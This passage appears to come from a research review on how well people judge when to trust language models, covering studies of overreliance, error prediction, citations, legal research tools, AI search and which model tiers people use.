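| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The second model can answer everything the first can and more, yet it is less accurate in use. It gives 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so the user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. This is likely for questions about drug doses but not for crossword clues.

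Vafa and colleagues also prove that a weaker model can outperform a better one for almost any pair in which the better model can answer everything the weaker one can. The better model only has to get at least one question wrong and the weaker one at least one right. The weaker model then wins if the user asks the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it passes. The proof doesn't show how often real users choose so badly.

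### Did GPT-4 do worse than smaller models?

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements across 79 tasks, from school subjects and law to logic puzzles, to find out how people generalise. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. People did not change their minds for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers used a program to look for pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates.

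The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would change their minds. They used its predictions to score eight models. Let *b* be the predicted belief that a model will get a question right, and let α be how much a wrong answer counts compared with a right one. Then

score = [total of *b* for right answers + α × total of (1 − *b*) for wrong answers] ÷ [number right + α × number wrong]

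A high score means people would expect the model to succeed where it succeeds and fail where it fails. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain confidence threshold. α is 1 at a threshold of 50%, while at 99% a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

| Confidence threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
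| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best at 50% and 90%, lost its lead at 95%, and came last at 99%, where Alpaca, one of the weakest models, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in those models.

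The differences behind this conclusion are very small. The best and worst models are 0.103 apart at the 50% threshold but only 0.013 apart at 99%. The scores come from 500 pairs of questions, and the paper gives no margins of error. If GPT-4 got a fifth of the questions wrong, its score at 99% would depend almost entirely on about 100 answers, so chance could well explain its last place. The three Llama-2 models also score lower at 99% the larger they are, which is some evidence of a real pattern. But with a second scoring method in the paper's appendix, GPT-4 still led at 95% and fell behind only at 98% and above.

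A more serious problem is that the score at 99% barely depends on how many mistakes a model makes. With α at 99, it is close to the average of 1 − *b* over the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score therefore means that people would be roughly 62% confident in it on the questions it fails, compared with roughly 61% for Alpaca. Suppose a weak model would get 60 of 100 questions wrong and a strong one 20, and people rely on them for 61% and 62% of those questions, respectively. People would then receive about 37 wrong answers from the weak model and 12 from the strong one. A model can have the worst score at 99% and still give its users far fewer wrong answers.

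The beliefs in the score also differ from those of real users. Participants did not know which model they were judging, so they could not expect more of GPT-4 than of Alpaca. They saw only one answer before revising their estimate, while regular users see hundreds. BERT predicted only whether a belief would change, and the researchers used averages to estimate the size of the change. They tested its predictions mainly on pairs it had rated very likely or very unlikely to change people's minds, but scored the models on random pairs, where it may be less accurate.

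The survey is better evidence about how people generalise than about which model is best, because all eight models in it are now obsolete. Vafa and colleagues found, for example, that people became more confident in Llama-2 70B after seeing it answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy, but it then failed to recognise which of two actions was clearly wrong. In a smaller comparison using chemistry and logic questions, people predicted other people's performance more accurately than they predicted that of language models. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with current models.

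### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known evidence that people misjudge a model's limits, an experiment with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group. Some got GPT-4, others got GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts, and the rest worked without AI. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

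On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. An online summary, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. The widely quoted "19% less likely" to be correct is the average difference, in percentage points, between the group without AI and the two groups with it.

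This is good evidence of overreliance among skilled people doing familiar work. Most consultants could solve the problem alone, so many of those who failed with GPT-4 would probably have succeeded without it. But the researchers chose the problem because GPT-4 was bad at it, so the result does not show how often such problems come up. The study also did not include a weaker model, which might have done less harm if its answer had looked obviously poor, or just as much if people had trusted it equally.

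The journal version dates from March 2026, but according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the working paper came out in September 2023. GPT-4 has long been replaced, and current models are much better at analysing spreadsheets, so the same problem may now be well within their abilities.

Uneven reliability harms users mainly when they cannot see it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well if its reliability varies in ways that people cannot easily infer. If a model is always right on nine of ten equally common kinds of task and always wrong on the tenth, users who know this can do the tenth kind themselves and rely on the model for the rest. Users who don't know this are no better off than with a model that is right 90% of the time on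 every kind of task.

### Do easy mistakes cost more trust than hard ones?

People often predict where a model will fail based on what they would find hard themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and people solved 67%. The problems that people found hard were no harder than the others for ChatGPT. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on them, though only about half as strongly as they expected of another person. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem also lowered their expectations of it more than seeing it fail a hard one.

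This way of thinking can lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. In another of their experiments, people were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems. After 60 rounds of choosing who should answer and seeing the result, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

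Using the AI for every problem was a mild mistake here. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, this strategy gets 66% of answers right, compared with 72% for the best strategy and about 50% for never using the AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that repeated use does not fully correct such misjudgements.

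Strange mistakes can also drive people away from a good product. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a real parenting-advice chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. Some of the useless answers misunderstood the question as a person might, for example by discussing where to install a car seat instead of which brand to buy. Others were just as useless but further off the subject. Of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odder ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot, so the effect on actual use is much less certain.

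But a recent experiment found no clear difference in how mistakes on easy tasks and mistakes on hard tasks affected people's reliance on AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The rules made it best to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

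People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen failures on hard ones. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.161), though a true difference of 3 cents would also fit the data. Evidence for the expected effect was clearer in questionnaires, where people's expectations of AI fell slightly more after easy failures than after hard ones (p = 0.036). The effect on bids seemed to come mainly from people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, but this finding comes from an unplanned follow-up analysis.

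The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the tool attempted the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, and people then saw a summary of how often it had failed. This made the pattern and the overall error rate easy to see. The diagrams also covered a fairly narrow range of difficulty, from chains of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The contrast is much greater when a model solves a research problem and then miscounts the coffee mugs in a photo. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), an older study, reports a result between the two. Participants rated an AI about 30 points lower when it missed someone near the tracks, even someone barely visible. They rated it only about 12 points lower still when the person was easy to see.

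The overall error rate clearly affected bids, but much less than it would have if people had cared only about their expected winnings and assumed the success rate would be the same as in the demonstration.

| Failures in ten demonstrations | Bid that matches the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The matching bid falls by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but people lowered their bids by only 6 cents, so they undervalued the most reliable tool by much more than the least reliable one. Participants had to write their own prompts, however, so anyone who doubted their ability to write them had good reason to bid less and give less weight to the tool's record. Even so, a gap of 40 percentage points, twice the gap between Ergo and Opus on Amazon's software tasks, had a surprisingly small effect on reliance.

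### Can people tell which answers are wrong?

A user who cannot predict an error may still recognise it when it appears. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with trivia questions and multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. Participants saw a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Ordinary users do not see these probabilities.

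The table shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would give 50%.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

People did only slightly better than guessing, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so people may place unwarranted trust in a model that writes more.

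Suppose a model is wrong 8% of the time, and a user checks the 10% of its answers that seem most doubtful. If confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with equal widths, a user who judges as well as these participants would check about 16% of the errors. Checking answers at random would cover 10% of the errors, and checking those with the lowest model confidence would cover about a third.

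People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. The study cannot show whether a stronger model's errors are harder to spot, because GPT-4o mini answered different questions from the other two. All three models are old, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that newer ones still have trouble telling which of their own answers are wrong. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its right answers. Most leading models rarely decline to answer.

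Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied how the predictability of failures changed as models improved. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science, and editing or reformatting text. The newer models gave more right answers, but the researchers call them "less reliable" because it had become harder to know when to trust them.

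"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" found that models did worse on questions that people consider hard, which gives users a useful rule of thumb. But the models also failed on some of the easiest questions, so there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. When early models didn't answer correctly, they often gave no real answer, while later models usually gave a plausible wrong one. Many of the early non-answers were irrelevant text rather than admissions of ignorance, but they were easy to recognize as failures.

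Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. People often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they knew were hard. Such mistakes were rare only on easy additions and on many of the anagrams, where anyone can check whether the letters match. The published results break these mistakes down by difficulty and not by model, so they don't show whether people catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

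The study left out models that reason at length before answering or use tools, as nearly all leading models now do. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The problem had therefore not disappeared by late 2024, but hand-picked examples cannot show how common it was, and those models are now obsolete too.

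### What do current models still get wrong?

The best recent evidence on easy questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) that tested 18 current models on 544 questions most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. The researchers asked each version four times and measured how often a model got all 16 answers for a group right.

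The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only about 86% of groups. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of groups with all 16 right ranged from 92.4% for the best model to 18.6% for the worst. The best current models are therefore much more dependable on easy questions than the weakest, but users could miss this difference if they tried each question only once.

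The best models' errors also cluster in certain groups of questions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, only about 61% of groups of 16 answers would be entirely correct. The actual figure is much higher. Someone who has seen a model fail on a question therefore has good reason to distrust its answers to very similar ones.

The results do not show how often current models fail on easy questions in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development and where a failure would seem absurd. Individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. The best models made fewer mistakes than a typical person, but they differed from people in which questions they missed.

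Images appeared in 58% of those questions, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger weakness using 85 visual problems. Three people solved 96.1% of them on average, while GPT-5.5 solved nine problems and Claude Fable 5 solved three, even though Fable 5 did very well on coding and reasoning tests. Newer versions of both models have since come out and may do better.

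Neither benchmark tested whether people could predict which questions the models would fail. Users who know that the models are weak on images could focus their checks there, but someone who has just watched Fable solve a hard programming problem may not think to check whether it can count the objects in a photo.

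## Do search, citations and specialised tools earn the trust they gain?

People who cannot predict a model's mistakes may still catch them if the product shows where its answers come from. Companies offer search, citations and specialised tools partly for this reason and partly to make the answers more accurate. Each of these features therefore earns extra trust if it makes more answers right or helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

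Experiments suggest that good sources help people reject wrong answers. But most people never open the sources, and links raise trust slightly even when one of them is broken. Specialised legal tools may lead to fewer invented cases than general chatbots, but they have made far more mistakes than some vendors implied in their advertising.

### How does retrieval work, and where do errors survive?

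Most of these add-ons depend on retrieval, which gives a model documents so that it doesn't have to rely only on its training. Software searches a collection, such as the web or a database of court decisions, for passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages, often with links to the documents.

Errors can enter at each step. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found two examples among nine answers they collected in January 2024 from the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. In one, the query was about government policy to fight inflation, but the search found an article on how governments fight deflation. The answer cited that article and included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation.

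The other query was about vaccines for adults. According to the answer, a booster every ten years was recommended for ages 19 to 26, but the cited article recommended boosters for a much wider age range. This time the article was relevant, but the model misread it. Anyone who opened either link could have found the mistake.

An answer can also be right while its citation does not support it. This does little harm to someone who only wants the answer, but it is a problem for a lawyer who copies the citation into a court filing.

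Even when each step in producing a cited answer is reliable, the errors add up. Suppose the search finds the right document 95% of the time, the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, and the citation supports the claim 95% of the time. If these steps fail independently, only about 86% of answers are correct at all three.

### A stronger model against a legal research tool

Buyers can often choose between a more capable general model and a specialised tool. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a randomised trial with 127 law students. The general model was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The specialised tool was vLex's Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources.

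Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, after some training in the tools. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, the six assignments resembled the work of a first- or second-year associate. They included a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement and a letter about whether a former employee could work for a competitor. Graders did not know which tool a student had used.

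LawNext (2025) gives the main results from the working paper:

| | Without AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on the four assignments that improved | – | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | – | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations found in the finished work | 4 | 11 | 3 |

A hallucination is false information that a model makes up, such as a court case that never happened. The students evidently made a few such errors without AI, though.

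Vincent and o1-preview both made students' work clearer, better organised and more professional. o1-preview, the stronger model, also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool reliably improved accuracy, which is surprising for Vincent because accuracy is the main reason to add retrieval. Law360 reports that Vincent made the work less accurate on one assignment. The clearest gain in accuracy came when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document that the researchers had given them.

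Work done with Vincent contained fewer hallucinations, but the numbers are small. There were 3 with Vincent, 11 with o1-preview and 4 without AI, each in about 250 assignments (roughly 1, 4 and 2 per 100). If each hallucination were equally likely to occur with either tool, a split as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time. For o1-preview against no AI, the equivalent figure is about 12%. Several hallucinations may also have come from the same assignment, which would weaken the evidence further. The results are consistent with retrieval reducing hallucinations, but the trial does not firmly establish that it does.

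The tools also differed in ways other than retrieval. Vincent supplies ready-made prompts, and o1-preview was unusually good at reasoning for its time. Giving students the same model with and without a legal database would test retrieval better.

The larger quality gains came with o1-preview and the largest time savings with Vincent, but students who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought o1-preview had helped more with speed and Vincent more with quality. They may have been counting dependable sources as part of quality, in which case they were partly right. But a tool made for lawyers that attaches real cases to its answers may also seem to produce better work than it does.

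### How accurate are tools sold as "hallucination-free"?

Some legal research companies have claimed that retrieval eliminates hallucinations, or have guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study of Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

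At those rates, a lawyer who relies on five answers has a 61% to 86% chance of using at least one that contains a hallucination, if the errors are independent. Lawyers who believe the advertising may also check answers less, and so lose some of the advantage of a more accurate tool.

These rates are much higher than the handful of hallucinations in the law-student trial, but Magesh and colleagues tested the tools' own answers, while Schwarcz and colleagues looked at finished work that students had a chance to correct. Vincent was also not among the three tools in the audit.

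vLex used the trial in its own marketing. In a press release, vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), the company announced that Vincent hallucinated "even less than humans". This rests on three hallucinations against four, a difference that means nothing statistically. The release also says that lawyers who use Vincent "are already outperforming lawyers who don't", but the participants in the trial were students.

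Specialised tools can have weaknesses that a general model does not. In October 2025, Vals AI (2025), which tests AI products, compared several legal research tools with ChatGPT. Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved the laws of more than one jurisdiction. Only ChatGPT did as well on these questions as on the others. The legal tool Counsel Stack ran out of time before answering one that asked for a survey of all 50 American states. Because there were only 14 questions of this type, the result is more useful for deciding which answers to check than for choosing the best product.

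General models can also overtake specialised ones. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, give the example of BloombergGPT, a model trained largely on financial data. It did better than GPT-3 on financial tasks, but GPT-4 later beat it on them while remaining useful for other tasks. A customer who chose BloombergGPT for its accuracy would have had good reason to do so only until GPT-4 overtook it, even though BloombergGPT had not changed.

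Legal AI has improved since these tests. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a later trial by Schwarcz and others with about 100 students, in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. The newer tools also produced better work than earlier models had. In a Stanford study described in Irish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, law professors wrote and answered 40 contract-law questions of the kind students ask. They then judged answers without knowing the source of each, and the AI did better than the professors. Neither result gives an error rate for citations, so they do not show whether the problem Magesh and colleagues found persists.

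Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers still submit invented cases to courts, despite court orders, training courses and published evidence that legal AI tools make more mistakes than their sellers suggest. Smyth (2026), making the case for the legal research company LexisNexis in Fortune, expects the market to eventually put a price on wrong legal answers. But buyers would first need to know how often each product is wrong, and Magesh and colleagues point out that these systems are hard to assess because they are closed.

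### Do links raise trust even when they are broken?

Li and Aral tested the effect of links separately from the quality of the answer. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults the nine answers from Google, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same wording, but some people also saw clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, from 1 to 7.

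References raised the average trust rating by 0.09 points. The answers had identical text with or without references, so the references didn't make them more accurate. The extra trust could be justified only if people used the links to check the answers, and few seem to have done so. People who had references made about one extra click for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each answer.

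The researchers also replaced one link in some answers with a bad one. Five of the bad links were broken and two led to irrelevant pages. Answers with a bad link scored 0.02 points lower than those with only good links, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated.

The evidence for this is good for broken links and weak for irrelevant ones. For all bad links together, the 95% interval rules out a loss of more than about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references had added. For irrelevant links alone, the interval runs from a loss of 0.14 points to a gain of 0.12, so one irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit. Each answer had only one bad link, so the experiment does not show how people respond when every reference is invented.

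The gain of 0.09 points is also small, on a scale whose highest and lowest ratings are six points apart. The main analysis probably overstates its precision, because it treats nine ratings by the same person as if they came from nine people. However, the effect of references remained significant when Li and Aral repeated the test by randomly reshuffling who had been in which group. The same check cast doubt on another of their findings, that people trust an answer slightly less when they think it comes from AI rather than ordinary search.

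### Do people use sources to catch mistakes?

The best evidence in favour of citations comes from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant web pages, some with both and some with neither.

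The first two columns of results below come from the experiment. The last two show how often people would be right overall if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time and they accepted its answers at the same rates.

| The answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | People's accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
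| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

With neither add-on, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points, though the 6-point increase alone could be due to chance. The two effects clearly differed (p = 0.002), so sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

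The increase in confidence from adding sources was also partly justified, because it was larger when the AI was right. When answers already had an explanation, sources raised people's confidence in their final answer by 0.57 points out of 7 if the AI was right and 0.14 if it was wrong. Without an explanation, the increases were 0.95 and 0.51, even though 68% of the people who received a wrong answer in that case accepted it.

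This improvement came from the minority who checked the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 did so every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source still usually answered incorrectly. They got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. People who click are probably more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

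People may check sources more in some settings than in others. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and these participants clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the larger experiment. Being watched may have made them more diligent, but people with a real decision to make may care more about the answer than someone paid $3.75 to take a survey.

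These results are compatible with Li and Aral's because the two experiments tested different things. Kim and colleagues varied whether the answer was right and always gave people good links, whereas Li and Aral changed only the quality of the links. Neither experiment tested wrong answers with invented sources, the combination most likely to mislead people. Kim and colleagues expect that bad sources would not help and might make things worse.

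### Explanations and displayed reasoning

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations led people to accept many more right answers but did not make them better at rejecting wrong ones. If anything, people accepted slightly more wrong answers. The table shows that an explanation alone would do more good than sources alone if the AI were right 90% of the time.

The best choice therefore depends on how accurate the model is. Sources without an explanation led to the highest accuracy in the experiment, but by the same calculation, providing both would be better once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Good current models would easily exceed that on most factual questions. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which the experiment did not test.

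Explanations can also reveal a mistake. The wrong answer about Brazil gave its population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, 70% of people accepted the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations were contradictory, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

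Some products display a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, before the answer. Users may take this as a record of how the model actually reached its conclusion. In the think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants saw even ChatGPT's ordinary explanations that way to some degree, often because the explanations went step by step or included sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. Kim and colleagues agree with those three, citing research that such explanations often do not reflect the process behind the answer.

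The experiment itself shows that an explanation may reveal little about that process. The researchers produced the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong option was correct, and it gave a plausible justification. Displayed reasoning could mislead people in the same way, but it could also help them, since a longer record has more places where a contradiction might show. Kim and colleagues' results make both effects plausible but do not show which would be larger.

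### AI search against ordinary search

Ordinary search gives people links to work out an answer from, while AI search gives them the answer directly. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, compared the two by asking 90 people to choose the delivery vehicle with more cargo space for its length in each of five pairs. Some used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that gave answers without links.

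People took 1.6 minutes per decision with the AI and 3.4 with ordinary search. On the first four pairs they were about equally accurate, at 95% with the AI and 92% with search. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, mixing up a Toyota 4Runner's seats-up and seats-down cargo space. On that pair, 47% of people using the AI chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using search.

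On the fifth pair, users were exactly as accurate as the AI. The AI gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle without asking again. The other 24 got a correct answer, often because they had worded the question differently or split it into parts, and all of them chose correctly.

Trust did not reflect this difference. Both groups rated the reliability of their results at 4 or 5 out of 5 on average, and AI users rated the overall experience much higher (4.4 against 3.1). Participants did the difficult pair last, just before the survey, so anyone who had noticed the mistake should still have remembered it.

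Whether AI search is still worthwhile depends on how often such questions come up and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose one decision in ten is like the fifth pair, and people do equally well with either tool on the rest. AI search would then save about 39 minutes for every extra wrong choice, which is worthwhile when choosing a film but not when buying a fleet of vans. A current product that looks up the figures might avoid the mistake, so the experiment is better evidence of what people do with a wrong answer than of how often AI search gives one.

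Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a warning about possible errors, with 120 new participants and the older GPT-3. The tool coloured figures red when the model had given them a low probability. On the difficult pair, 53% chose correctly when only low-probability figures were coloured, and 58% when high-probability figures were also marked in green, compared with 26% without colours. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not rise, and may have fallen slightly. Unlike the links in Li and Aral's experiment, the colours improved accuracy without increasing trust.

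The warnings were more useful in this setup than they would usually be, because the researchers had arranged for the model to have the correct figures after the first query on the difficult pair. Anyone who asked again was therefore likely to get the right answer, whereas ordinary users may get the same mistake. Li and Aral also found that coloured highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, but they gave everyone answers with the same wording and did not test whether the highlighting improved people's decisions.

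### Do users know when a product has searched?

People can trust search the right amount only if they know whether it took place. Hasan and colleagues argue that simple chat interfaces hide most of what produces an answer, including databases, checks and other software. Their examples include Morgan Stanley, whose advisers see a finished meeting summary but none of the systems that produced it. The argument is about how products work and includes no measure of what users believe.

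Spatharioti and colleagues called their AI an "experimental AI-generated search tool", although it ran no searches and answered from what GPT-3.5 had learned in training. People still rated it as reliable as a real search engine, but some who gave it lower ratings complained that they could not verify its answers without sources.

Turning search on also does not guarantee that a model will use it. In the summer of 2024, Kim and colleagues put their factual questions to ChatGPT with web browsing allowed, but none of its answers included a source, so they had to get their links from another product, Perplexity. A user who saw that browsing was on might reasonably have assumed that ChatGPT had looked the answers up.

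Other people get an AI answer without asking for one. Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 real queries through Google in late 2024, and 42% of those sent from the United States returned an AI summary. Across the seven countries they studied, about half of all health queries did. Add-ons can also work without users seeing them, as the prompt rewriting did in Jahani and colleagues' image experiment.

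## Which tier do people choose, and does a better model make them more dependent?

Most people use whichever model a product gives them. Few households pay for AI, and people on free plans often have no choice of model. Subscribers who can choose use stronger models somewhat more for better-paid work, but the product and its default settings seem to influence their choice more.

It is less clear whether a better model makes people more dependent. People can learn less when an AI does their work for them, but this depends heavily on how the product is designed. The main experiments also did not compare tiers.

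### Who has access to the stronger models?

Only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, according to *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026), an NPR story. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) gives the same figure for the bank's own customers, and may be NPR's source. CBS News reports 2%, citing another bank, PNC. These figures exclude subscriptions that employers pay for, so they undercount the people with access to paid tiers.

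In *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, Illingworth (2026) compares these numbers with a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults had used a chatbot. Most people who use one at home must therefore be on a free plan.

Few paying customers buy the most expensive plans. Bank of America households that pay for AI spend a median of $20 a month, and only 7% of them, or about one in 500 of all the bank's households, spend more than $100. Income makes less difference than one might expect. According to Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, about 5% of consumers with incomes above $150,000 paid for AI in early 2026, compared with 2.4% to 3.7% in the lower income groups.

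Free ChatGPT users were once limited mainly in how much they could use it. In early 2026 they had the same base model as subscribers but could send fewer messages, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026). In August, OpenAI gave them unlimited text chats but moved them to GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes as the smallest model in its family. They still get Luna with GPT-6, while most subscribers get Sol. Free users can also search the web, analyse data, upload files and create images, within limits described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. The free version of Anthropic's Claude can analyse text and images and write basic code, and CBS News reports that a $17-a-month plan offers more memory and usage.

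For factual questions, the free model may not be much worse than the paid one. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an internal test with detailed financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the older model made errors in 20 of every 100 answers, Luna would make them in 7.6 and Sol in 6.4. On these questions, a newer model reduced errors much more than a higher tier did. The gap between tiers may be larger on harder tasks such as programming.

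### Do people pick stronger models for harder work?

Anthropic (2026) examined which tier Claude subscribers chose in a week of conversations from February 2026. Sonnet, the middle tier, was the default, but 51% of paid use on Claude's website and apps involved Opus, then the top tier. Subscribers used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks, compared with 45% of educational ones.

Anthropic also matched conversations to occupations and compared the use of Opus with their wages. For every extra $10 an hour an occupation paid, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points among ordinary users and 2.8 points among developers who build Claude into their own software. Developers pay for each token, so they have more reason to match the model to the task.

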